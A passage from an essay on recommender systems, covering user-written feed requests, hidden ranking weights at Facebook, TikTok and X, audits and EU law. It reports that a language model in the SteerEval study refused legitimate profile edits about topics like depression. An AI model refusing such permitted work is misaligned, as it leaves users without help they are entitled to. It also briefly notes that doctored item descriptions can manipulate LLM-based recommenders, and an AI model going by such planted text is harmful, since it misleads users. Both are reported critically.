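| C, friend's post | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

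At w = 0.1 the order stays at A, C, B, even though the system has interpreted her request correctly. The lecture passes her friend's post when w exceeds 0.11 and the clip when w exceeds 0.2, so at w = 0.5 the order is B, A, C. If nothing changes after a request, she can't tell whether the system misinterpreted it or whether w, which operators would normally choose, is too low.

The clip remains ahead of her friend's post because she asked for lectures and said nothing about clips. If she had asked not to see angry posts, the match might be 0 for the clip and 1 for the other two. At w = 0.5, the scores would then be 1.30 for her friend's post, 1.20 for the lecture and 0.90 for the clip. People who want less of something may need to say so, and some systems handle such requests badly.

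In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues changed the formula slightly by ranking all films once by base score and once by match, then combining each film's two positions. This worked better than adding the raw scores. They suspect that the scores were distributed too differently to add sensibly. Positions ignore how far apart the scores are, which can matter a good deal. In the example, the two orders are opposites (A, C, B and B, C, A), so equal weights would produce a three-way tie, and any greater weight on the request would put the clip last.

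They set w to 0.995. If w is the request's weight in an average of the two rankings, one place in the ranking by match to the request counts as much as 199 places in the ranking by predicted engagement. The catalogue held about 87,000 films, so a user's history could still affect the order of films that fitted the request about equally well, but it could have little other effect.

### How well requests worked

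Carroll and colleagues first tested how much requests can change a user's recommendations. They picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's top ten resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade, like those on the film site Letterboxd, already brought the lists much closer. A language model then compared the lists and wrote requests, with up to three rounds of refinement. The requests cut the remaining distance by about 30 per cent for users with similar tastes and by up to 45 per cent for users with very different ones.

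The distance is between the average embeddings of the two lists, so a short distance means the films are similar, not necessarily the same. In many cases the two lists had no film in common. The simulated user could also see exactly what it was aiming for, whereas real users seldom know which ten films they want. The test also kept the simulated user's best attempt.

In the second test, 19 Letterboxd users looked for films with a system that had learned from their own ratings. Each user spent eight minutes with only the filters and eight minutes with both filters and written requests, in varying order.

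| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except those in effort and in films marked "Interested" were statistically significant. Participants liked being able to describe a mood that no genre captures. One began with a detailed request and then decided to be vaguer, because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for.

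Ratings of control and satisfaction are weak evidence by themselves, since people in an earlier experiment were also more satisfied when given settings that did nothing. The fall in films already seen is better evidence because it reflects a change in the list. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Their participants were also film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, who had sat down to choose a film. Someone casually scrolling through a feed may never type a request.

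CTRL-Rec also cannot yet handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as a request for half lectures and half posts from friends, because it scores each item's match to the request separately.

### When a request for less brings more

*SteerEval*, published in January 2026, tested both directions. It studied editable profiles, but its main result matters for any system that compares texts by their embeddings. A language model wrote a profile from 50 films in a user's history, and *SteerEval* then added a sentence such as "The user does not want to see mystery movies." The system ranked the same 100 films before and after the edit, and half of them belonged to the category named in the added sentence.

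The test covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as that a dog dies, with ten users for each. That makes 940 trials in each direction. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen film from the category ranks above a randomly chosen film from outside it. It is 1 if all the films in the category come first, 0 if they all come last and 0.5 if the order is random. Two methods of ranking gave these average changes:

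| Ranking method | After asking for more | After asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film against the profile | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Embedding similarity between profile and film | +0.064 | +0.047 |

Embedding similarity was the better method when people wanted more of something, but when they wanted less, it did the opposite of what they asked. With 50 films in the category and 50 outside it, a change of 0.01 moves the average film in the category by half a place. A request for less therefore raised the unwanted films by about 2.4 places with embeddings and lowered them by about 1.3 places when a language model did the scoring. *SteerEval* acknowledges that the effects are small, though the language model moved 76 of the 94 categories in the right direction.

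This probably happens because an embedding captures a text's topic more strongly than what the text says about that topic. In a simplified embedding with one number for history and one for horror, a profile that mentions only history is (1, 0), and a horror film at (0, 1) scores 0 against it. Suppose the user adds that she doesn't want horror films. If the model captures the topic but not the negation, the profile becomes something like (1, 0.3), and the horror film's score rises to 0.3 when she needed it to fall to −0.3. This behaviour is often sensible for a search engine, since a page of advice on avoiding horror films is about horror films.

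Models can learn to handle negation. Öncel and colleagues rewrote profiles so that "enjoys horror" became "dislikes horror". A model trained only on descriptions of what people like did not respond reliably to the change. Another model, trained on profiles that also listed dislikes, taken from films that users had rated two stars or lower, consistently recommended less of the rejected genre. CTRL-Rec could also learn to handle negation, because its embedding models are trained to imitate a language model that can process it, and some of its training requests were to filter films out. *SteerEval* used an embedding model without such training.

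Users can sometimes avoid the problem by deleting a preference instead of negating it. When Öncel and colleagues removed every reference to a genre from a profile, the system recommended less of it. But users can delete only what the profile already mentions. For example, a viewer whose dog has just died may want to avoid films in which dogs die, but she will find no mention of them in her profile to delete.

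That request also failed because the system lacked information about the films. Even when a language model did the scoring, asking for no films in which the dog dies changed the score by only −0.001, about a twentieth of a place. The model worked from each film's title and a short description, which rarely says whether the dog dies. When the test added the answer to each description, the average effect of asking for less grew from −0.027 to −0.168, more than eight places. Missing information about the films therefore limited the results more than failure to understand the request. The language model was also a small one from 2024, and a current one would have information about more films. It would still have none about a clip posted this morning unless the system analysed the clip itself.

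Safety training also caused failures. *SteerEval* dropped 53 content warnings because the language model often refused to edit the profile or badly misunderstood the topic, especially when the edit was meant to bring up more films involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health problems. A person may have good reasons to look for films about depression, and a refusal would leave her worse off than an ordinary genre menu would.

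Systems that depend on descriptions are also easier to deceive. Wang and colleagues report that small, malicious changes to an item's text can promote or demote it, and that recommender systems built on language models are especially vulnerable. The maker of the angry clips could label them "calm history lectures" and collect the points meant for real ones. Several groups have trained language models to spot doctored descriptions. Checking the video itself would be safer, and it is feasible. Öncel and colleagues used models to describe trailers, which took about five seconds of computing per trailer.

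### Requests on Threads and Bluesky

Threads, Meta's rival to X, began accepting written requests to change a user's feed in February 2026. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), users wrote a public post that began "Dear Algo" and said what they wanted to see more or less of, and their feeds changed for three days. Others could repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. The feature was available in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom.

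Public requests spread easily, but they deter the people who may need them most. Someone recovering from an eating disorder would have had to tell everyone which posts she wanted to avoid. In June Meta announced a private version, "Your Algo", in *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). Requests now last one, three or seven days, according to The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users, and adds a feed control*. Interaksyon's *Meta’s Threads reaches 500 million monthly users, rolls out new features* (2026) lists Canada as the fifth country in the rollout.

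The time limit suits a request to hide spoilers until the weekend, but it is a nuisance for the viewer's complaint. Even with the longest limit, she would have to make the same request six times to cover a six-week election campaign. Meta's February announcement contains no figures on how much a request changes the feed, and outsiders have not yet tested this as they tested the buttons on YouTube and TikTok.

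Bluesky, a smaller social network, already let people subscribe to feeds that other users had built, but building one required programming. In March 2026 its former chief executive, Jay Graber, presented Attie, a separate app in which a person describes a feed and an AI model builds it. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* quotes a sample prompt asking for electronic music and experimental sound. Graber wrote that using the app feels "more like having a conversation than configuring software", as quoted in MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. The app runs on Anthropic's Claude and opened by invitation only, with a waiting list, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026).

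Attie gives users more power than Threads does, because the user's description defines the whole feed instead of adjusting one that Meta has designed. It also requires more planning. Malki and colleagues, who have used language models to build custom Bluesky feeds, recommend letting people make small changes inside the feed as they read (quoted in Carroll and colleagues). Someone who has just seen her third angry clip knows what she wants to change, but she may forget by the time she opens another app.

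### Stated and revealed preferences

When a viewer asks for lectures but then watches clips, the system has to give more weight to either her request or her behaviour. Operators have traditionally relied on revealed preferences, for some good reasons. People act far more often than they write requests. Carroll and colleagues accept that users will put only a small part of what they like into words, so a system must infer the rest from behaviour. A request for history lectures leaves out which period the viewer likes, how long a lecture she will sit through and which lecturers bore her, but her viewing history contains evidence of all three.

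People's requests can also be a poor guide to what they will enjoy. A user may request lectures because she wants to be someone who watches them, then close the app after ten minutes. Requests also go out of date. If she typed one in a bad mood in October, a system that still followed it in March would serve her worse than one that took into account what she had watched since. The short time limits on Threads address this, but she has to repeat any request she still wants followed.

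One reason to use stated preferences is that people don't always want more of what they watch. Clips may hold a user's attention because they annoy her. Her history also reflects what the system chose to show her, so it is weak evidence of how she would respond to a different feed. In the CTRL-Rec paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that requests could help people counter divisive content that they don't want and that ranking by engagement amplifies. They cite Milli and colleagues (2025) among others, and Smitha Milli also co-wrote CTRL-Rec.

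Radlinski and colleagues add that a written profile can express aspirations, which no record of past behaviour contains. A woman who has given up drinking may ask for no more videos about cocktails because she knows she would watch them.

Accuracy tests tend to favour revealed preferences because they usually treat what users did as the right answer. In *SteerEval*, a ranking is accurate if it puts the film the user watched next near the top, so any edit that asks for a change counts as noise. Text profiles are less accurate partly because they really do lose information about taste. But a system that did exactly what the woman asked would also score lower whenever she would have watched a cocktail video.

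Critics of stated preferences also worry about echo chambers, since users could ask never to see opposing views. But users could also ask to see them, and one of the requests Carroll and colleagues use to introduce their method is for respectful posts from a different perspective. It's unclear which kind of request people would make more often, and a study of 19 people choosing films isn't enough to tell.

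A viewer's request and her viewing history often don't conflict. If she asks for lectures, the system can use her history to choose which ones. When the two contradict each other, her request should get more weight, because she meant only the request as an instruction. Her corrections of fact should get even more weight. If she says that her nephew watched the clips, the amount of viewing on that tablet is not evidence that she is wrong.

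## Hidden controls and why they block accountability

Whether the viewer's request for lectures outweighs her history depends on the request weight, w. On most services only the operator knows how large w is or whether it changed last week. This makes it a hidden control, a setting that changes recommendations and that only the operator can see or move. A feed can have many of them:

- weights on predicted reactions, such as the 10 for a reply in the earlier example
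- manual boosts, with which staff push a chosen video into people's feeds
- demotions, which lower the score of posts or accounts that carry a certain label or appear on a list
- multipliers for everything that certain accounts post
- experiments that give part of the audience a different ranking
- the weight of users' own requests and rejections

What outsiders know about these settings comes mostly from leaked documents, employees who talked to journalists, and code that X has published.

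### Facebook's formula

The best-documented case is Facebook's treatment of emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on internal documents, says that in 2017 the company began to count each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes. People had been posting and talking to each other less, and Facebook wanted to reverse this. Choosing a reaction takes slightly more effort than pressing "like", so the company treated it as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression. In public, it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

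Staff soon suspected that the change would favour posts that made people angry. In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight of reactions again in 2020, to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the weight of anger to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

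Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. This is a fair correction. Facebook can be blamed for keeping a rule that rewarded anger after its own staff had pointed out the effect, but not for setting out to reward anger. In 2019 it also dropped a proposal to give different emotions different weights. Users could not have complained about this at the time, because they didn't know the weights.

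Other weights were much larger. A reply could count as much as 30 likes, and a live video could get a weight of 600 until Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Merrill and Oremus also describe how Facebook repeatedly set high weights for new features so that people would adopt them. If an operator gives a reaction extra weight to promote a new button but cites only conversation as the justification, it leaves out the real reason.

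Facebook's demotions sometimes failed without anyone noticing. When its systems flagged a post as harmful, they could cut its ranking score in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, enough to rank first even when halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Until then, Facebook could have told a user in good faith that it demoted harmful posts while they stayed at the top of her feed.

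The documents also describe experiments that Facebook ran on some of its users. In one, it switched off safety measures for a group of users to test whether the measures worked, and those users saw more misinformation and more shocking material. In another, it showed some people's posts more often to randomly chosen friends to see whether the pairs would then keep in closer touch. A user in such a group who saw her feed change would naturally look for the cause in her own or her friends' behavior.

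### Boosts for chosen videos and accounts

TikTok staff can push a video into people's feeds by hand, a practice they call heating. Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed this, and The Verge's *TikTok confirms that its own employees can decide what goes viral* reported the company's confirmation. TikTok said it used heating to introduce celebrities and new creators to users, who see no label on the heated videos.

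The known figures on the scale of heating seem to conflict. According to an internal TikTok document quoted by Futurism, heated videos accounted for 1 to 2 per cent of daily views. In eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven* (2023), a spokesperson said they made up about 0.002 per cent of the videos in For You feeds and that only a few people in the United States could approve them there. Both figures could be right if the first counts views and the second counts videos, but each heated video would then get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one. The figures may also cover different countries or periods, and TikTok has an interest in quoting the smaller one.

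Heating could also make a generic explanation misleading. If staff have heated a video until millions have seen it, "this video is popular in your country" is true but leaves out how it became popular.

Twitter's best-known multiplier applied only to the account of its owner, Elon Musk. In February 2023 his post about the Super Bowl got about 9.1 million views, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, reports that about 80 people then worked on the problem under threat of dismissal. They introduced a "power user multiplier" that multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The new code also exempted him from the filters and from the rule that stops a single account from flooding the feed. In the three-item example, a post with a score of 0.001 would normally never reach the screen,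 but the multiplier would raise its score to 1.00 and put it ahead of the angry clip.

Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. ADM+S's *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* describes data, examined by Timothy Graham of the Queensland University of Technology, that appeared to fit the article's claim. Reach figures can show that something changed, but they can't establish the factor of 1,000 or the reason for it. Platformer also reports that some engineers thought Musk's posts had been appearing only about half as often as they should, so part of the increase may have come from fixing a fault. It says the company soon lowered the factor but doesn't give the new value.

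### What X's published code shows

About six weeks later, on 31 March 2023, Twitter published part of its recommendation code. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He considered the weights the most useful thing Twitter had revealed. Twitter changed them so often that it stored them outside the code, and it had to publish them in a separate file. It withheld the trained models and the data behind them because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. It also withheld most of the code that detects posts that break the rules, fearing that people would use it to evade detection. CSMaP called the release "highly redacted, incomplete".

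The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times as many views, because scores affect reach through a complex feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and the gain depends on the user and the post. Even the immediate effect on a single feed varies. In the three-item example, doubling the score of any one item, even the lecture, would put it first. If every other candidate scored above 2, the same doubling would not change what the viewer saw first.

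In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements people see, and to do so again every four weeks with notes on the changes. The release that followed was in one respect less informative than the 2023 release. PPC Land (2026) noted that it left out the values of the weights, the ranking of advertisements, the trained model and any version history. VentureBeat (2026) also reported that developers who examined the code could not find the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* questioned whether publishing part of the code would clarify anything.

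The release of 13 August 2026 went much further. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights X was using, among them these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

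A reply therefore had ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the invented example. Some readers concluded that one report would cancel out 468 likes, and the next day X added a note that the weights apply to the predicted probability of each action. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

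The release also showed that X multiplied scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and could cut the scores of further posts by the same author to a quarter. Another rule could lift a recent post by an author with few followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, though some of its settings depended on the experimental group.

X had also made much of its system of demotion labels public. Some labels hide a post from everyone except the author's followers, so the author still gets the usual responses from regular readers and may not notice the restriction. One label, marked for emergency use only, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. In a statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), X said it wanted people to be able to find out whether a platform was limiting their reach.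 Its new tool, Under the Hood, lets some users download a summary of the labels applied to their account and posts in the past month. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticised the tool for providing mostly aggregate statistics in raw data files. The tool is also meant for people who post, so readers still can't find out which posts a label kept from them.

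Publishing a file doesn't prove that the operator uses it, so readers have to trust the operator unless outsiders can check the running system. Musk seems to have recognised this in July, when he promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### One list, several causes

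In the three-item example, the order is A (angry clip), C (friend's post), B (history lecture). Suppose the operator cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1 overnight. The friend's post now scores 0.62, the lecture 0.61 and the clip 0.54, so the order becomes C, B, A. If the viewer pressed "not interested" on a clip the evening before, she will probably think the button finally worked. When the operator restores the old weight a month later and the clips return, she may conclude that the button has stopped working, or that she undid its effect by watching something.

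The problem is worse when a control seems to fail. If she asks for history lectures and w is 0.5, the order should be B, A, C. Instead she gets A, B, C. At least four different causes would produce this list:

| What happened | A, angry clip | B, history lecture | C, friend's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator secretly multiplied the clip's base score by 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| The operator set w to 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.815 |
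| The system misjudged how well the lecture fits her request (0.35 instead of 1) | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.85 |
| The predicted chance that she will reply to the clip rose from 4 to 8 per cent | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

The viewer sees only the order, which is the same in all four cases, but each case calls for a different response. If there is a secret boost, she should ask the operator to justify it. If w is too low, she should ask for her requests to count for more. If the system misjudged the lecture, rewording the request might help. If the prediction is wrong, she needs to correct her profile. If she guesses the wrong cause, she can get a truthful answer that doesn't help. For example, if she accuses the operator of favouring the clip's maker when the real cause is a low w, the operator can honestly reply that it favours nobody.

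A longer list would give her more evidence. Suppose a second lecture has a base score of 0.60 and fits her request perfectly. With the secret boost and w at 0.5, it scores 1.10 and ranks above her friend's post. With no boost and w at 0.15, it scores 0.75 and ranks below. She could tell the two cases apart by the second lecture's position if she knew the base scores, but she never sees them, and they change as she uses the app. The operator could find out which case applies by checking its own ranking records.

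The viewer can hold someone accountable for the clip's position only if she can point to a decision that person could have made differently. Two of the four cases involve such a decision, but she can't tell whether hers is one of them.

### Shifting the blame to users

A visible control that has little effect may be worse than none, because it gives users a reason to blame themselves. When w is 0.15, a viewer who sees no improvement is likely to think she worded her request badly. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues often blamed themselves for the feed's behaviour.

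Facebook's emoji reactions are a real example. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something. Merrill and Oremus point out that Facebook would then have shown them more of the same. To someone who didn't know how Facebook weighted the reactions, the record of a user who followed this advice would have looked like evidence that she wanted upsetting posts.

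Operators can fairly reply that users' choices shape what they see. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, accounts that consistently rejected cooking videos got far fewer of them. But the user's share of the responsibility depends on how much her choices count in the ranking, and the operator decides that too. An operator that refers complaints to its settings page should at least publish how far those settings can lower an item's rank when all the other ranking factors favour it.

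### The case for secrecy

Operators most often defend secrecy by arguing that published rules help manipulators. Facebook often said that it kept its system secret to avoid giving people with bad intentions a playbook. The danger is real, and X's releases have already led to a good deal of advice for posters. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists what the system rewards and penalises, from copied links to replies typed too quickly. By November 2026 X had added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks.

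But people also manipulate systems whose rules are secret. Facebook used to count a comment consisting of a single full stop as 15 likes, and users learned to exploit this although the company had never published the weight. In January 2026 VentureBeat advised businesses to have employees react to a company post within ten minutes to push it up the feed, even though the weights were missing from the code it was discussing. Professional posters can experiment until they find out what works, but most ordinary users can't, so secrecy hides more from ordinary users than from the people it is meant to stop.

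Narayanan argues that operators can detect manipulation and design systems that resist it, though he adds that this is difficult, especially for a company that has dismissed many of its engineers. On X, for example, a report or block affects the ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed, according to Antipov. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together should therefore have little effect, even if everyone in the group knows that a report has a weight of −234.

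The argument for secrecy is stronger for some settings than for others. A spammer who learns the exact threshold of a spam detector can stay just below it. He gains little from learning that a reply is worth ten likes, because he probably assumed already that replies are valuable. An operator could therefore publish its weights and multipliers while keeping its detectors private. Some demotions would still be unexplained, which Narayanan considers a major gap because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone, instead of removing them. Telling an author which label her post received would reduce the gap without revealing how the detector works.

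Operators also regard ranking systems as trade secrets. Reporting on Twitter's first release, Fortune (2023) compared internet companies' treatment of their algorithms to governments' treatment of state secrets. CSMaP noted that it was unusual for a technology company to open up something so central to how it makes money. Yet the general design is well known, and in Narayanan's view the data matter much more than the code. Models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm. A rival that copied X's weight for replies would still lack the records it needs to predict who will reply to what. The weights may reveal something about a company's commercial priorities, but users and regulators have reason to ask about those priorities.

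Frequent changes to the settings, the third argument against publishing them, are a good reason to publish a dated record instead of a single list. A list from March may be wrong by May, and several versions are in use at once during an A/B test. Operators must already track which version each group of users received, because they could not interpret their experiments otherwise.

### Publishing weights and change logs

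Since August, readers of X's code have been able to follow changes in its weights. Mick lists five values for "not interested": −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release. Mick concludes that a rejection now counts more heavily against a post.

This is true in absolute terms, but a ranking depends on how the weights compare with one another. The weight of a like was 0.5 in August, according to Antipov, and is now 0.708, according to Mick. One predicted "not interested" therefore cancelled out 86 predicted likes in August and cancels out about 79 now. However, "not interested" has become more important relative to a report, whose weight is still −234. A change log has to cover every weight, because a list of changes to only one can suggest the opposite of what happened to a particular post.

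Even detailed logs can omit the setting that determines whether a rule applies. X has written a rule that gives a post no credit for predicted replies if the post is labelled as fishing for them. In the three-item example, this would cut the angry clip's score by 0.40 and drop it from first place to last. Mick found that everything around the rule was switched on, but the last switch was missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the rule was in force.

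A complete log of weights, multipliers and request weights would still help the viewer a great deal. She could check whether either of the first two causes in the table, the secret boost or the low w, was responsible. She could also join everyone else affected by the reply weight in objecting to it publicly, without needing an explanation of her own feed. If Facebook had published its weights in 2017, outsiders could have asked about the angry reaction years before the documents leaked. Facebook might not have changed it any sooner, since its own staff had raised the problem early and waited three years.

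The other two causes concern the viewer's own request and profile, which a public log doesn't contain. For those she needs a personal record of the predictions behind her ranking and her experimental group. Manual boosts such as heating would need their own log, because staff choose the videos individually. The Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step". A label on each heated video would be simple, and platforms already label paid advertising.

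### Outside audits

An audit doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, because auditors see what the feed shows their test accounts. They can notice a change the operator didn't log, but they usually can't tell what caused it. A study of X's feed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X shows people who call themselves Democrats more posts designed to provoke anger, but the exact reason is unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). A hidden setting could produce such a pattern, but so could differences in how Democrats and other users behave or in what people post.

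Audits are also hard to repeat. When Mosnar and colleagues reran earlier tests of TikTok in early 2025, the work took about nine months of one person's time, spread over five months. The code for one earlier study was incomplete, and the code for another was no longer available. Some accounts in the earlier tests had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos, which would have given the system the wrong information about their interests. TikTok changed the structure of its pages several times during the new tests. It also banned five of the test accounts towards the end of the audit and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the test couldn't be run.

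The choice of measure affected the results too. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos shown to different accounts to find out how much a user's location matters. By a strict measure, the feeds of accounts in the United States were 25 to 38 per cent alike, and most feeds from other countries were about ten times less similar. By a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag, the figures were 80 to 90 per cent within the United States and about 65 per cent otherwise. Location matters by either measure, but its effect looks much larger by the strict one.

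Two measures of personalisation gave opposite results for watch time. The first was a fall in video popularity, since earlier research had found that feeds move towards less popular videos as TikTok learns a user's tastes. Popularity fell by only 2 per cent for accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer, compared with 38 per cent for the control accounts, so longer watching seemed to make the feed less personal. But when personalisation was measured by hashtags, watch time had the strongest effect of all the actions tested.

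Findings also go out of date. TikTok may have changed its system in the three years between the older study, which found that following mattered most, and the newer one, which found that watching did. Differences in method could also explain the disagreement. So could the test accounts' use of TikTok's website, because the company's data omitted most likes and follows made there, even by ordinary users, but included those made in the mobile app. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only 10 per cent similar in the newer study, compared with 35 per cent in the older one. The more the feeds of identical accounts differ by chance, the more accounts an auditor needs to detect a modest boost.

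Audits still have value. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests after a short interval and reached the same conclusions, so a careful audit can be a reliable snapshot. They recommend audits that run continuously, cover several platforms and imitate real users more closely. A continuous audit would have a good chance of catching a sudden change such as the boost to Musk's posts, which showed people a dozen or more of his posts and replies at once, but it would be much less likely to catch a small change in the weight given to users' requests.

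Audits and published logs would be more useful together. If an operator announced on Monday that it had cut the reply weight from 10 to 1, auditors could check whether posts that attract replies fell on Tuesday. If the clips fell on a day when the log showed no change, auditors would have a specific question to ask the operator. Auditors with access to the operator's internal records could also distinguish all four causes in the table.

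### Letting someone else do the ranking

Users could have somebody else rank posts instead of trying to find out how the operator ranks them. In 2020 a group at Stanford led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that large platforms allow this through middleware, software from independent companies that filters or orders a platform's content for the user. Bluesky's custom feeds already work roughly this way. Whoever builds a feed runs a program that selects and orders posts from the network's public stream, and the app displays the resulting list. A user can subscribe to several feeds and switch between them.

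This reveals little directly about the operator's hidden controls, but it lets the viewer escape some of them. A provider that weighted replies at 1 would show her C, B, A in that order, without anyone persuading the operator to change its formula. If she compares the feeds and finds the lecture first in one and last in the operator's, she learns that lectures are available and that the operator's ranking keeps them down, but not whether the cause is a weight, a multiplier or her own profile.

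How much of the operator's control she escapes depends on what the provider receives. Bluesky's feed builders can choose posts from the public stream themselves. If a service passed on only its own 500 candidates, the operator could still leave out the lecture during retrieval, and the provider couldn't bring it back by reordering the rest. If the provider also relied on the operator's predictions, the operator would control those too. A browser extension that reorders the posts on a page has even less control, since it can work only with posts the operator has already sent.

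Good personal rankings also require personal data. A provider needs the viewer's watch history to predict which lectures she will finish, and many people would hesitate to give that to a small company they know little about. Her friends also haven't agreed to let the provider read posts they shared only with her. A provider that uses only public posts and a written description of her interests avoids these problems, but it will know less about her taste than the operator does.

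Changing the company that ranks the posts does not remove hidden controls either. A feed builder could give the maker of the clips a secret multiplier in return for payment, and the viewer would be no better able to detect it. She could, however, switch to another provider if several can rank the same posts, so one that ignored her complaints would risk losing her. On most platforms, rejecting the operator's ranking means giving up recommendations altogether or leaving the friends who post there.

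That pressure works only if enough people switch, and the low use of existing controls suggests that most will stay with the default feed. The operator's weights would still determine what those people see, so third-party ranking doesn't remove the need for publication and audits.

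## Legal rights to explanation, choice and appeal

Few operators will publish all their weights or let outsiders rank their posts unless they are forced to, so users also need the law to put pressure on them. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, has provisions specifically for recommender systems, and its data protection law gives people rights over the records used to produce a ranking. Viewers in the EU have more say over which kind of feed they get than over any one item in it.

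### Choosing a feed under the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what people see and explain why some matter more than others. The article covers services that publish what their users post, such as YouTube, TikTok and X, but exempts small companies. It generally doesn't cover services that show only films they have licensed.

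This right does cover ordinary recommendations, because it applies to the parameters that rank the angry clip above the lecture. But every viewer gets the same text, and it needn't contain any numbers. An operator could write that replies matter most because they show that a post has started a conversation, which would give the viewer a reason for the reply weight without telling her that it is 10. Even so, the duty to give reasons for the parameters' relative importance is probably the nearest EU law comes to requiring operators to justify a ranking rule.

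Article 27 doesn't require a platform to offer any options. A platform that offers several must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the service where the ranking appears.

Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. This version might show the newest or most popular posts first. The viewer can therefore choose a feed that her October replies don't affect, but that feed would also no longer reflect her interest in history. Article 38 doesn't entitle her to a personalised feed that gives replies less weight.

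Article 25 bans platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed choices. It applies to the controls around a feed, such as a prompt that repeatedly asks people to return to the personalised version after they have left it. It would be hard to use against the order of the items in the feed. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

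The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would fill much of that gap. The act's ban on manipulative interfaces closely follows the wording of Article 25 but covers every business that deals with consumers online, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A blacklist would prohibit some designs outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the act entered into force.

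### Reasons and appeals for people who post

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes their posts because it considers them illegal or against its terms. The platform must say what it did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to appeal. A lower place in the ranking can count as a demotion, so the article covers many shadowbans. It doesn't cover a post that ranks low only because the system predicts little interest in it.

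The Amsterdam District Court applied these rules in 2024, when Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued X after it made his account harder to find. The court held that X had not explained the restriction properly. In a separate ruling under data protection law, it found that the restriction affected him significantly, partly because he used the account for his work. A reader who missed his posts would have had a much weaker claim.

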